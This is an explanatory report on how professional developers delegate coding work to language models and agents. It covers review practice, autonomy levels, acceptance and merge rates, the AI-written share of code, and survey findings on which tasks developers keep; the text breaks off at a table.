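# How professional developers divide coding work with language models: what they accept, what they review and what they keep

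## What happens when a developer delegates code to a language model?

Most professional software is kept in a codebase, a shared collection of files that many people change, often over years. Until recently, people typed nearly every line. Since 2021, language models, which produce text or code in reply to a written prompt, have done a growing share of the typing, and developers spend more of their time describing what they want and judging the result. Delegation can range from accepting a tool's suggested ending for a line of code to handing over a whole task and coming back an hour later. The work left to the developer differs a good deal between these cases, and the easiest way to see it is to follow one small change from the request to the finished product.

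Suppose a company has an internal web page that lists every sale it has made. A manager asks for a date filter, with boxes for a start date and an end date, so that the page lists only the sales between them.

### The change by hand

The developer has to decide what the request means. Does the range include sales made on the end date? Does a day begin at midnight for the customer or for the head office? What happens if someone enters the dates backwards? The manager probably didn't think about any of this. The developer usually settles these points while finding the files that build the page, changing the code that fetches sales from the database and adding the two boxes. The developer then writes tests, which are short programs that run the new code on known examples. A useful test would place a sale at one minute to midnight on the last day and check that it shows up.

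So far, the version that everyone else uses has not changed. The developer works on a branch, a separate version of the code, and saves the work in commits, each a recorded step with a short message. When the filter seems finished, the developer opens a pull request, which *About pull requests*, a page from the code-hosting company GitHub, defines as a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. A pull request contains a written description, the commits, the results of automated checks and the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. Colleagues comment on particular lines and the developer revises. Once the team's required reviews and checks are complete, someone merges the change into the shared code.

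The person who submits a pull request is its author and is responsible for it. Before submitting, the author reads and tests the code, a step called the self-check. Someone else then does the code review. A developer who types a change by hand has seen every line even before the self-check. When a model writes the code, the author can submit it without reading it, and the reviewer becomes the first person to read it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who collects working practices for coding agents, advises against this: "Don't file pull requests with code you haven't reviewed yourself."

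### What code review is for

Developers most often name catching mistakes as their main reason for reviewing code. In 2012, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft employees review code, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. Finding defects was the main reason for 44% of the programmers, and improving the code in ways that don't affect correctness, such as making it easier to read, was the main reason for 39%. But 29% of the comments concerned improvements of that kind and only 14% concerned defects, most of them small logic errors. Bacchelli and Bird attributed this gap to how well reviewers understand the code. Programmers said that finding defects required a deeper understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, and reviewers who don't know the files often lack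 it.

Review also spreads knowledge. Fewer than one programmer in ten ranked this first, yet all but one of the people interviewed mentioned it unprompted. Whoever reviews the date filter learns where the sales query is and that the company now counts days by head-office time, so they can repair the filter if its author leaves. Teams also use review to keep everyone informed of changes. One developer added the team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everybody would hear of a change before it went in. Managers hoped that review would weaken any one person's sense of owning a piece of code.

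A developer who approves a change also takes responsibility for it. One developer quoted in *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) says that approving a change "puts my name on it". The Microsoft percentages come from one company, years before language models wrote code, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same list of purposes for current practice.

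Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer used to be able to read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept up without anyone planning for it, and that people learned how the system fitted together by reading each other's diffs.

### Completion and chat

Code completion is older than language models. Microsoft's IntelliSense, which *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) dates to 1997, used fixed rules to suggest names that were valid at the cursor. GitHub Copilot, available in preview from June 2021, used a language model to suggest whole lines or functions.

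With such a tool, the developer adding the date filter types the name of a function, perhaps "sales between", and a likely body appears in pale text. The developer can accept it with one key, ignore it and keep typing, or accept it and then edit. These decisions come every few seconds, and some will be wrong. For example, the suggested code might compare each sale with midnight at the *start* of the end date, which drops the whole last day without any error message. The code looks right, so the developer has to catch the mistake. Nearly all the other work is unchanged, and the developer still chooses the files, runs the tests, writes the description and opens the pull request.

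Chat tools, which spread after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, work on larger pieces of code. The developer describes the filter in a sentence or two, gets back a complete function, and pastes it into the right file. If the function fails, the developer copies the error message into the chat and tries again. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) groups completion and chat together because both produce text that a person must read, adapt, put in place and run.

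### Handing the change to a coding agent

A coding agent takes over the work of carrying code and results back and forth. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes a surrounding program, the harness, that gives the model a list of tools, such as one that runs a command in the terminal. When the model's output contains a tool request in the agreed format, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. For the date filter, the model might request a search for the sales page, then an edit, then a run of the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds its output to the text and the model requests another edit. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool request.

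Delegating code to a language model became practical quite suddenly. Quispe and Xu trace the change on SWE-bench, a set of real GitHub problems that a model must fix within the original codebase. In late 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of them. By May 2025 the leading model solved more than 70% of a human-validated version of the set. The first well-known agents, Devin and SWE-agent, date from March 2024. Agent modes began reaching popular code editors that November, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent followed in the first half of 2025. Willison places a further jump in quality in November 2025.

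Developers who delegate code to a language model still work on the task, but at different points. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own tasks and had them diagram the process. The resulting diagram has seven stages.

Delegation starts with a plan. One participant wrote down the situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for. The questions about midnight and the end date now belong in the plan, because the developer will no longer run into them while typing, and the agent will guess at whatever the plan leaves open. In many tools, the agent also drafts its own plan. *Waypoint* (2026) notes that such a plan shows the developer the intended actions before any file changes. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) says the developer can approve the plan or send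 it back.

While the agent ran, some participants read along and stopped it when something looked wrong. Others started planning another task while they waited, and one watched YouTube.

The next stage is the self-check, which Park and colleagues call review. The developer reads the diff, runs the tests and tries the filter in the browser. If the last day's sales are missing, the developer can tell the agent what is wrong ("teach") or correct the line by hand, which participants did when it was quicker. The developer then checks the result again. The last stage, which is optional, is to update the standing instructions that agents read at the start of a task, so that the next report also uses head-office time.

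Observing 19 people for about 40 minutes each can show which activities exist, but it is weak evidence of how much of a working week each one takes. Several participants were graduate students or were building prototypes, and the diagrams end before any colleague sees the code.

According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer using an assistant in the editor still creates the branch, writes the commit messages and description, and opens the pull request. The cloud agent, which runs in the background on GitHub's machines, can also do these things. Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development* divides the agent's workflow into assignment, analysis, development, pull request, review and iteration, with the developer acting at assignment and review. GitHub also treats the person who asked for the change much like an author. If a team requires approvals, that person can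 approve the agent's pull request, but GitHub doesn't count the approval, so someone else has to approve it too.

| Step | By hand | With code completion | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling what the filter should do | Developer decides while working | Developer decides while working | Developer decides in the plan; the agent fills any gaps |
| Writing the code | Developer writes | Developer writes, and accepts or rejects suggestions | Agent writes; developer watches or does something else |
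| Testing | Developer writes and runs tests | Developer writes tests with suggestions, and runs them | Agent writes and runs tests; developer may repeat them |
| Self-check | Largely happens during typing | Happens at each suggestion, often quickly | A separate task, which the developer can skip |
| Commit messages and description | Developer writes | Developer writes | Agent can write them |
| Code review | A colleague checks and approves | A colleague checks and approves | A colleague who did not request the change checks and approves |
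| Merge | A person merges | A person merges | A person merges, unless the team lets software do it |

### Five levels of autonomy

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators faced the problem of dividing work between people and machines long before language models. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes how people who only watch a machine work tend to notice failures late, trust the machine too much and lose the skill they need to step in. As a remedy, Kaber and Endsley looked for arrangements between manual control and full automation. They distinguished ten, according to whether the human, the computer or both monitor the system, come up with options, choose one and carry it out.

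A simpler scale of five levels goes back to Endsley and Kiris, who in 1995 studied people navigating with the help of an expert system, a program that gives rule-based advice. When the system failed, slower decisions were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation, and how much control people had kept strongly affected that understanding. Choudhuri and colleagues adapted the scale to software for a survey of developers at Microsoft. The scale orders arrangements by who decides and who acts.

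| Level | Who decides and who acts | The date filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | The developer does both | The developer types the code, the tests and the description |
| 2. AI suggests | The developer does both, with AI advice | A chat tool points out the midnight problem; the developer writes the code |
| 3. AI produces, the developer must approve | AI acts; the developer decides | An agent writes the filter, which takes effect only after the developer signs off |
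| 4. AI proceeds unless the developer vetoes | AI does both; the developer can stop it | An agent writes the filter, which merges once the tests pass unless the developer steps in |
| 5. AI acts alone | AI does both | The manager's request starts an agent, which writes, tests and merges the filter |

Two of the steps matter more than the others. Choudhuri and colleagues call the step from level 2 to level 3 the action boundary, where AI begins to produce the work itself. The step from level 3 to level 4 is the decision-making boundary, where the developer's approval becomes optional. Code completion is a little hard to place because it falls near the action boundary. A suggested variable name is plainly level 2, but a developer who accepts a twenty-line function has approved work that a model produced, which is close to level 3.

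Levels 4 and 5 already exist in practice. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* describes auto-merge, a setting that automatically merges a pull request once it meets the team's requirements. The date filter is still at level 3 if those requirements include a human approval, but moves to level 4 if they consist only of automated tests. GitHub's cloud agent can also start on a schedule, or when someone files a request, without a developer assigning the task. Newman and colleagues cite a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of the code. By contrast, the guidelines of the security organisation OWASP and the operating-system project Debian require human review of every pull request.

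A level applies to a task and the person with authority over it, so one pull request can involve several levels. The author may let an agent write the filter but write the description without help. Or the author may submit the agent's code unread, which is level 5 for the author but level 3 for the team, because a colleague must still approve the change.

### Three measures of what survives

To measure how much generated code survives, researchers count it at different points along this path. The acceptance rate is the share of a model's suggestions or attempts that a developer keeps. The merge rate is the share of submitted pull requests that are merged. The AI-written share is the proportion of committed or merged code that a model produced.

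These measures can differ even for the date filter. Suppose the developer discards the agent's first two attempts and submits the third unchanged, and a colleague approves it. The developer has accepted one attempt in three, but the only pull request has merged, and the model wrote every line of the merged code. A high merge rate can therefore accompany a low acceptance rate, because developers discard many failures before anyone else sees them.

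## How much of the code that models write do developers keep?

Published figures range from under a third to over 90%. Most of them can be true at once because they use different denominators. Suppose a coding agent makes six attempts at a task, each 100 lines long. The developer rejects five, rewrites 10 lines of the sixth and merges it. The developer has accepted 17% of the attempts (one of six) and kept 15% of the generated lines (90 of 600). The agent wrote 90 of the 100 merged lines, so the AI-written share of the merged code is 90%. The merge rate is 100% if it counts only attempts submitted for merging and the sixth was the only one submitted.

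The rejected attempts don't affect the last two figures. If the agent had needed sixty attempts, the acceptance rate would have dropped below 2%, but the AI-written share would still be 90%. So a company can truthfully say that a model writes nearly all its code even if its developers discard most of the model's output.

### Suggestions and attempts

Acceptance rates were the first measure, because completion tools can log every suggestion and keypress. In Copilot's early years, developers accepted about 30% of suggestions. That figure is now out of date, and it was always rough because it counted a closing bracket the same as a twenty-line function and left out any later edits or deletions.

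Agents have no equivalent standard figure, since an attempt can be any size. In *How I use LLMs as a staff engineer in 2026*, Sean Goedecke (2026) writes that he starts every change by asking an agent to solve the problem. He rejects most of the results after about thirty seconds because the change isn't what he had in mind, and he reviews the rest properly. On difficult tasks he often rejects five or six attempts, sometimes more, before he finds one good enough to work with or gives up and writes the change himself. He almost always edits an agent's version before submitting it, if only to remove surplus comments.

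Goedecke's acceptance rate must be well under half, and on hard tasks it is close to that of the worked example. His pull requests would still count as almost entirely AI-written, because the discarded attempts would leave no trace in the shared code. He is one engineer describing his own habits, but his account explains how a developer can use a model heavily while accepting little of its output, since a rejection that takes thirty seconds wastes little time.

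*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and traces committed lines to either the person or the agent. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% ended up in a commit, and developers dropped 29.8% before committing. The agents overwrote about 8%, typically after the developer had objected, and developers rewrote less than 3% by hand. So developers in this sample seldom repaired agent code line by line.

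In the same data, agents wrote an average of 55.3% of the committed lines in a session. They wrote practically all of them in 41% of sessions and none in 25%. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's output when it wrote practically all the committed code and 55.9% when both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have done better work in the sessions where it wrote practically everything, or the developers may have looked less closely.

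The 59% is probably an overestimate. The tool links its records to commits, so it may miss sessions that developers abandon after thirty seconds. The developers also volunteered, and people who install a logger for their coding agents are likely to be enthusiastic about those agents.

### Merge rates

Pull requests on public projects are easy to count, so much of the research on agents reports merge rates, but some of these rates include requests that are still open and others don't. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests, of which 71.5% had merged, 21.6% had closed without merging and 6.9% were still open. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) counts only closed requests, merged or not, and reports merge rates of 76.8% for 31,268 agent requests and 82.8% for 6,135 human ones. The two agent figures agree, since leaving out the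 open requests raises the first paper's rate from 71.5% to 76.8%. The company LogicStar, which tracks agent activity on GitHub, also leaves out open requests because it considers them either awaiting review or forgotten.

The rates differ much more between tools. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 closed agent requests in 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), from the commercial tracker Amplifying, has more recent figures. Some of its weekly totals look wrong (the Copilot agent's output falls by 99% in four weeks), so its rates need some caution. For Copilot, however, Amplifying's *github copilot* (2026) gives a similar rate of 68.2%, based on 115,560 requests opened between August and October 2026.

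| Source | Divided by | Codex | Claude Code | Copilot agent | Devin | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* | All requests | 82.6% | – | 43.0% | 53.8% | – |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Closed requests | 90.0% | 75.8% | 69.4% | 37.8% | – |
| LogicStar | Closed requests | 93.4% | 87.3% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 80.3% |
| Amplifying | Recent settled requests | 84.7% | 91.1% | 67.6% | – | – |

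An average over all agents depends heavily on which tool supplies most of the sample. In the Python projects, the overall rate was 77%, but it falls to 55% without Codex, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the requests.

Some of the difference in the table comes from who opens the pull request, so the table is not simply a ranking of quality. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure files, which configure servers, networks and access permissions. Some requests came openly from an agent. Others came from a developer's account, but their commits contained traces of an agent, such as a line naming it as co-author. Maintainers merged 76.3% of the openly agent-made requests, 78.9% of the human ones and 87.4% of the agent-assisted ones from developers'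 accounts. For Copilot alone, the rate was 70.3% when the agent opened the request and 86.6% when a developer pushed its commits. Developers can discard bad attempts before pushing the commits, which probably explains part of the gap.

The 87.4% merge rate also depends on where developers use agents. In repositories where they do, maintainers merge 86.2% of human requests too, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. Barrak and colleagues therefore compared requests within the same repository, adjusting for size, tool and month. Before this adjustment, maintainers appeared to merge agent-assisted requests 8.5 percentage points more often than human ones. After it, they merged agent-assisted requests 4.0 points less often than human ones, and openly agent-made requests 10.4 points less often.

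Agent-assisted requests from developers' accounts were accepted about as often as human ones when they created, extended, modified or repaired infrastructure, but 11.6 points less often when they upgraded versions. However, the researchers read ten of the refused upgrades and found that four had gone stale and newer updates had replaced three more. Only four of the 60 refused agent requests they read had closed for reasons that explicitly concerned agent-made work.

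The differences between types of change are larger in a single demanding codebase. Microsoft (2026) published ten months of records for dotnet/runtime, the core of its .NET programming platform. Maintainers merged 67.9% of the closed pull requests from Copilot's cloud agent and 87.1% of those from Microsoft staff. The agent's rate was 84.7% for removing old code, 75.6% for tests, 69.4% for bug fixes, 64.5% for new features and 54.5% for performance work. Its overall rate rose from 38.1% to 69% once the team gave it build instructions and access to the packages it needed.

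These numbers are hardly flattering to Copilot, even though Microsoft sells it. They are also hard to compare with the staff's own numbers, because the agent was given different work. Staff kept the harder work for themselves, which should have raised the agent's merge rate, but they also used the agent for experiments they never expected to merge, which lowered it. In one case the agent made the requested change correctly, but the tests it had to alter showed that the existing behaviour was intentional. The engineer closed the pull request and counted the attempt as useful.

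Human pull requests have a higher merge rate than agent ones partly because many developers can merge their own work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent and 953 human requests handled by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent requests and 53% of the human ones. Approved requests merged at similar rates, 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Among requests that nobody else had approved, 12% of the agent ones merged, compared with 61% of the human ones, which their authors usually merged themselves.

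### Edits inside merged pull requests

A merge rate counts a pull request as merged even if people rewrote half of it. In dotnet/runtime, people pushed their own commits to 52% of the agent requests that merged, while only 10% of merged human requests contained commits from someone other than the author. According to Microsoft, making a correction was often faster than describing it. Agent requests merged 86.2% of the time when they included human commits and 55.1% of the time when they didn't. This difference doesn't prove that the human commits caused more requests to merge, because people had little reason to repair a request they had already decided to drop.

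These edits can be large. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) looks at agent requests that developers modified before accepting them. Edits by core developers, a project's central contributors, averaged 55.4% of the added lines, and edits by peripheral contributors averaged 40.4%. Most of the edits were modest, but a minority of very heavy rewrites raised the core average.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of how often people step in. Only 56 of 364 merged agent pull requests (15.4%) showed a reviewer asking the agent for revisions or committing a change directly. Copilot and Devin accounted for 54 of those cases, while Codex had one in 167 requests and Claude Code had none. Claude Code users probably make their corrections before they open the pull request, as Goedecke does, so studies of GitHub data miss them.

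### The AI-written share

The highest figures come from companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) and 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) report the 90% figure.

Anthropic's earlier statements don't fit neatly with the filing. LeadDev's *Why AI isn't writing most of your code (yet)* (2026), published in April, quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Two months later, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported the company's figure as over 80% of new production code merged. Cherny was most likely speaking loosely, and "contributions" may not cover the same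 things as merged production code, so the real share probably didn't fall by a fifth and then recover. LeadDev also points out that Cherny's claim is good marketing for a company that sells coding tools. The filing deserves more weight than a social-media post because a company faces legal consequences for misleading investors, but Anthropic was using it to sell shares.

Developers elsewhere gave far lower estimates, at least early in the year. LeadDev surveyed 400 engineers and asked how much of their organisation's new code was created at least in part with an AI tool. Among those who could answer, 52% said no more than 25%, and only 4% said more than three-quarters. Even a function with one accepted suggestion would count, so the question's wording can't explain the low answers. But respondents were estimating for a whole organisation, and few engineers can see how all their colleagues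 work. The answers were different at companies with fewer than ten engineers, where 45% said that more than half of the new code came from AI tools.

DX, a company that sells measurement software to engineering managers, repeats its survey every quarter. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) puts the average share of AI-authored code at 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026 and 51.9% for the second, across more than 400 companies. It counts code that AI generated "without major human rewrites", a stricter definition than LeadDev's. DX treats the answers as a measure of how much work developers hand over, rather than a count of code. It warns that people may overlook code from agents that run unattended, or exaggerate because they think their managers want to see AI use. The size of the increase is also uncertain, since DX's *The State of AI Impact in Engineering*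 (2026) gives 34% for the same first quarter. Either first-quarter figure still implies a steep rise within a few months, which makes LeadDev's result look dated by the end of the year. Sonar (2026), which sells code-checking software, got 42% by asking about code that was AI-generated or assisted.

Records kept by tools avoid the guesswork but cover particular groups of users. The 55.3% from Baumann and colleagues is the most direct measurement because they attributed individual lines, but it describes volunteers on public projects. Greptile (2026), which sells AI review, counts whole pull requests. In its records, the share with evidence that AI wrote them from start to finish grew from 0.86% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026. This measure is strict because it excludes pull requests that a person and an agent wrote together, but teams that buy AI review probably use more AI than most.

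Counts of declared AI use are at the bottom of the range. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searches commits to 5,682 heavily used open-source repositories for explicit signs of AI, such as an agent named as co-author. It finds them in 2.93% of commits over a year and in 5.32% in July 2026. These are minimums, because code that a developer accepts in an editor and commits under their own name often carries no such sign. The trend is more informative than the level, although part of the rise could come from tools that have started to label their commits.

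None of these numbers is a good estimate for software development as a whole. Anthropic's 90% comes from a company that builds the model and has strong reasons to use it, and the 5% reflects what people disclose in old, widely used projects. About half is plausible for ordinary companies in mid-2026, but that estimate relies mainly on what developers told firms that sell to their managers.

### How long merged code lasts

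Developers may still change or delete code in the months after it passes review. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories. The lines and the main result come from their earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026). By the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines. These percentages weight every pull request equally and exclude third-party code copied into the project.

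The researchers also estimated a hazard ratio, which is the chance that an agent line that has lasted to a given point will be changed next, divided by the same chance for a human line. Within the same repository the ratio was 0.83, so an agent line was about 17% less likely than a human line to be changed next. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, the ratio was 0.76. For Devin, which takes on whole tasks, it was 0.95, too close to 1 to distinguish from no difference.

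Other researchers have reached different answers. Popescu and colleagues found that human code lasts longer than agent code. Xia and Miller found similar lifetimes for both, but more bug-fixing in agent code. Rahman and colleagues suspected that differences in method explained the disagreement, so they ran 88 versions of the analysis on their own data. Some choices changed the results substantially. For example, counting every line equally and including copied third-party code raised the share of human lines modified from 34.5% to 50.3%, because replacing one copied library changes thousands of lines at once.

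For supervised agents, the analysis choices changed the size of the advantage but almost never its direction. Devin's code appeared to be modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions, but only when the analysis treated every line as independent. Lines in one repository often change together in the same commit. When the analysis accounted for that, only 3 of the 22 versions still showed the difference, no more than when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

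This is decent evidence against the idea that teams soon replace the agent code they merge. It is weaker evidence of quality, because developers change good code when they add features and leave bad code alone when they have no reason to open the file. The lines in the study had also survived any rejection and editing before the merge, so we can infer little from them about typical agent output.

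Reverts, where a team undoes a merged change entirely, are a clearer sign of trouble, and they are rare for both agents and humans. In dotnet/runtime, the team reverted 3 of 535 merged pull requests from agents (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%), too few reverts to show whether the rates differ. Greptile's much larger sample from April 2026 has 1.19 reverts per 1,000 merged pull requests for Codex, 1.80 for Claude, 2.72 for humans and 3.50 for Devin.

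## Which tasks do developers hand over, and which do they keep?

Merge rates cover only the work that developers gave to a model, so they leave out work such as the harder changes that Microsoft's .NET staff kept for themselves. To study that work, researchers have to ask developers about it or watch them. The largest source is a survey of Microsoft developers, which three papers use. Researchers have since asked similar questions in smaller studies elsewhere.

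### One survey, three papers

Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, asked why developers want AI help with some tasks and resist it with others. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, used the written answers to describe 22 AI systems that developers would like to have. *You Shall Not Pass!*, the source of the five-level scale, estimates how much autonomy developers would accept in each kind of work.

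These three papers almost certainly rest on the same survey answers, so their agreement is no evidence that other developers would answer the same way. In July 2025, the researchers emailed the survey to 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses. They excluded 152 incomplete responses, 59 with patterned answers (such as the same option throughout), 98 that failed an attention check and 24 from people with no experience of AI tools. That leaves 860, the sample in the first two papers, and *To Copilot and Beyond* names the 2025 survey as its source. *You Shall Not Pass!* reports the same 8,000 invitations, 1,193 responses and four exclusions, then excludes another 412 people whose written answers had no usable content, which leaves 448. Some of the quotations also match, including the participant numbers.

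*You Shall Not Pass!* appeared in July 2026, but the developers answered its survey a year earlier, before the jump in model quality that Willison places in November 2025. They described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what limits they wanted on it. Nobody compared these answers with what the developers later did. Only 15% of the people invited responded, and the final sample leaves out those who had little to write, so it probably overrepresents developers with strong opinions about AI.

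### How written answers became autonomy levels

Each developer chose two or three areas of work and answered two open questions about each: where they wanted AI to play the biggest role, and what they did not want it to handle and why. Choudhuri and colleagues split the answers by task into 1,535 responses and looked in each for the highest level of AI autonomy the developer would tolerate.

They assigned each answer a level by applying a fixed series of tests, in order of increasing autonomy, and stopping at the first one that fitted. A developer who wanted AI to do the work but insisted on approving it was therefore placed at level 3, even if the rest of the answer was enthusiastic. About 8% of the answers fell between two levels.

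Three language models from different companies applied the tests separately, and their majority vote decided each result. Two researchers then recoded the answers of 67 developers by hand. Their agreement with each other and with the models was between 0.92 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The coders mostly agreed on how to read the answers, but short answers leave out conditions. One developer wrote that implementation "shouldn't require too much oversight". The coders put this at level 5, where AI acts alone, although the wording allows for some oversight. This may explain why the coders put more answers at level 5 (16%) than at level 4 (10%), where the developer keeps a veto, since someone who asks AI to take over testing may not think to mention a veto.

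### Where developers set the limit

The median answer was level 3, and 74% of answers were at or below it. In the date filter example, the typical developer would let an agent write the code but would want to sign it off. Developers set a lower limit for design and planning, and for what the researchers call meta-work, which covers documentation, learning, research, mentoring and communication with stakeholders (the people who commission or depend on the software).

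| Kind of work | Median limit | Odds ratio against development | Readily handed over | Usually kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Level 3 | 1 (baseline) | Routine code, postponed maintenance | Large restructuring, changes that need unwritten knowledge |
| Quality and risk | Level 3 | 1.67 | Writing tests, security scans | Final approval in code review |
| Infrastructure and operations | Level 3 | 0.79 (not statistically significant) | Build set-up, collecting logs after a failure | Changes to live systems |
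| Design and planning | Level 2 | 0.42 | Splitting an agreed design into tasks | The final choice of design |
| Meta-work | Level 2 | 0.33 | Documentation, first drafts | Mentoring, sensitive messages to clients |

An odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of answers about development went past level 3. The odds are then 30 to 70, or 0.43. For meta-work, multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.33 gives odds of 0.14, or a chance of about 12%. The same calculation with the other odds ratios gives about 15% for design and planning and 42% for quality and risk. An odds ratio of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean "a third as likely", though it comes close when the chances are small.

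The categories are broad, and the ratio for meta-work doesn't represent documentation well. Developers were fairly happy for AI to write documentation subject to their approval, but many wanted no AI at all in mentoring. One called mentoring "a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology". In design, they worried more about consequences, because a wrong early decision can derail a whole project and is hard to undo.

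The result for quality and risk needs the most caution. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that developers will delegate more of this work because testing and review already include a check, so a mistake by the AI does less harm. That's plausible, but 26% of the raw answers in this category were above level 3, the same share as in the whole survey. The higher odds probably depend on the statistical model, which adjusts for who answered and how they rated the tasks.

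### The two boundaries

Developers also rated each task on how much it matters (value), how much they identify with it and enjoy it (identity), how responsible they feel for the result (accountability) and how much mental effort it takes (demand). Choudhuri and colleagues tested whether these ratings were associated with crossing the action boundary, where AI starts to produce the work, or the decision-making boundary, where the developer's approval becomes optional.

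Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. When their accountability rating was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), the odds that they were willing were 0.82 times as high. That would lower the share of willing developers from 60% to about 55%, for example. One developer didn't want AI to "handle" any design work, "given that I am accountable for it", but welcomed its feedback.

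Developers who identified more with a task were less willing to make their approval optional (odds ratio 0.78), and those who found it more demanding were more willing (1.20). Overall, 26% of answers went past level 3, making approval optional. Applied to that share, the odds ratios give about 22% and 30%. One developer who loved coding would still give it up completely because "there is simply too much work to do". Experience with AI and tolerance for risk were also associated with greater willingness to make approval optional, but years of experience in software were not.

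All of these effects are small, and the division between the boundaries is less certain than Choudhuri and colleagues suggest. They describe accountability as acting at the first boundary and identity at the second. The odds ratio is 0.91 for accountability at the second boundary and 0.89 for identity at the first. Neither is clearly different from 1, which would mean no effect, but neither is clearly different from 0.82 or 0.78 either. Both feelings may make developers a little more cautious at both boundaries.

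In *AI Where It Matters*, developers who felt more accountable for a task were slightly more open to AI help with it and used AI for it more often. People who expect blame for a mistake may like a second opinion but prefer to do the work themselves. Developers were less open to AI help with tasks they identified with, but reported using AI more for those tasks.

The four ratings, the developers' traits and the kind of work together explain only about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy (a marginal R-squared of 0.07), which matters more than any of the individual ratios. The figure rises to 49% when the statistical model also includes each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy. So some developers are consistently much more permissive than others, for reasons the survey mostly did not capture. A developer's answers about other tasks would predict how much autonomy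 they accept for a given task better than the task itself would. The survey measured only the limits developers stated. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) examines whether the person or the activity matters more for the autonomy developers grant in practice.

### Bounded delegation

In *To Copilot and Beyond*, half of the 353 developers who gave usable answers about development wanted help with technical debt, the maintenance that builds up in old code. They wanted this help as small pull requests that a person could review. In the other areas, the most common requests were tests that cover a new change (45%), documentation that keeps up with the code (46%), help finding the cause of alerts and failures (41%) and a tool that turns an agreed design into a work plan (31%).

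Developers attached conditions to each request. The maintenance tool should stay within the agreed scope even when it finds other code worth tidying. The planning tool must not assign work to colleagues or message them without permission. A review assistant could point out problems but not approve a pull request, and a tool for investigating failures could read a live system's records but not change the system. Across the 22 systems, developers wanted AI to stay within a stated task, show where its information came from, indicate when it is uncertain and have as little access as possible.

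Choudhuri and colleagues call this pattern "bounded delegation". Developers would hand over the chores around their work but, in the paper's words, "never the craft itself". This matters partly because coding takes up only about a tenth of a developer's day, according to earlier studies they cite, so someone who delegated all of it would still have most of the day's work to do.

Bounded delegation convincingly describes what many people asked for, but "never" is too strong. Some developers in the survey would let AI write software with little or no oversight, including the one who loved coding but had too much to do. The survey also asked everyone what AI should *not* handle, which helps explain why the answers contain so many limits.

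The paper is also inconsistent about the reason for the limits. The introduction attributes them to professional identity, accountability and ownership, not to what AI can do. In the discussion, some of the limits reflect the unreliability of current tools and may shift as models improve, while others reflect developers' wish to keep control of decisions. The discussion's explanation is more believable because developers repeatedly complained about wrong answers and missing context.

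### What experienced developers gave to agents

The Microsoft survey covered AI tools of all kinds. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied only coding agents, between August and October 2025. They watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each, interviewed them, and surveyed 99 others. Everyone had at least three years of professional experience. They found the survey respondents through public projects connected with AI tools and models, and only 6% of those contacted replied, so the respondents are mostly enthusiasts.

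Huang and colleagues counted how many respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
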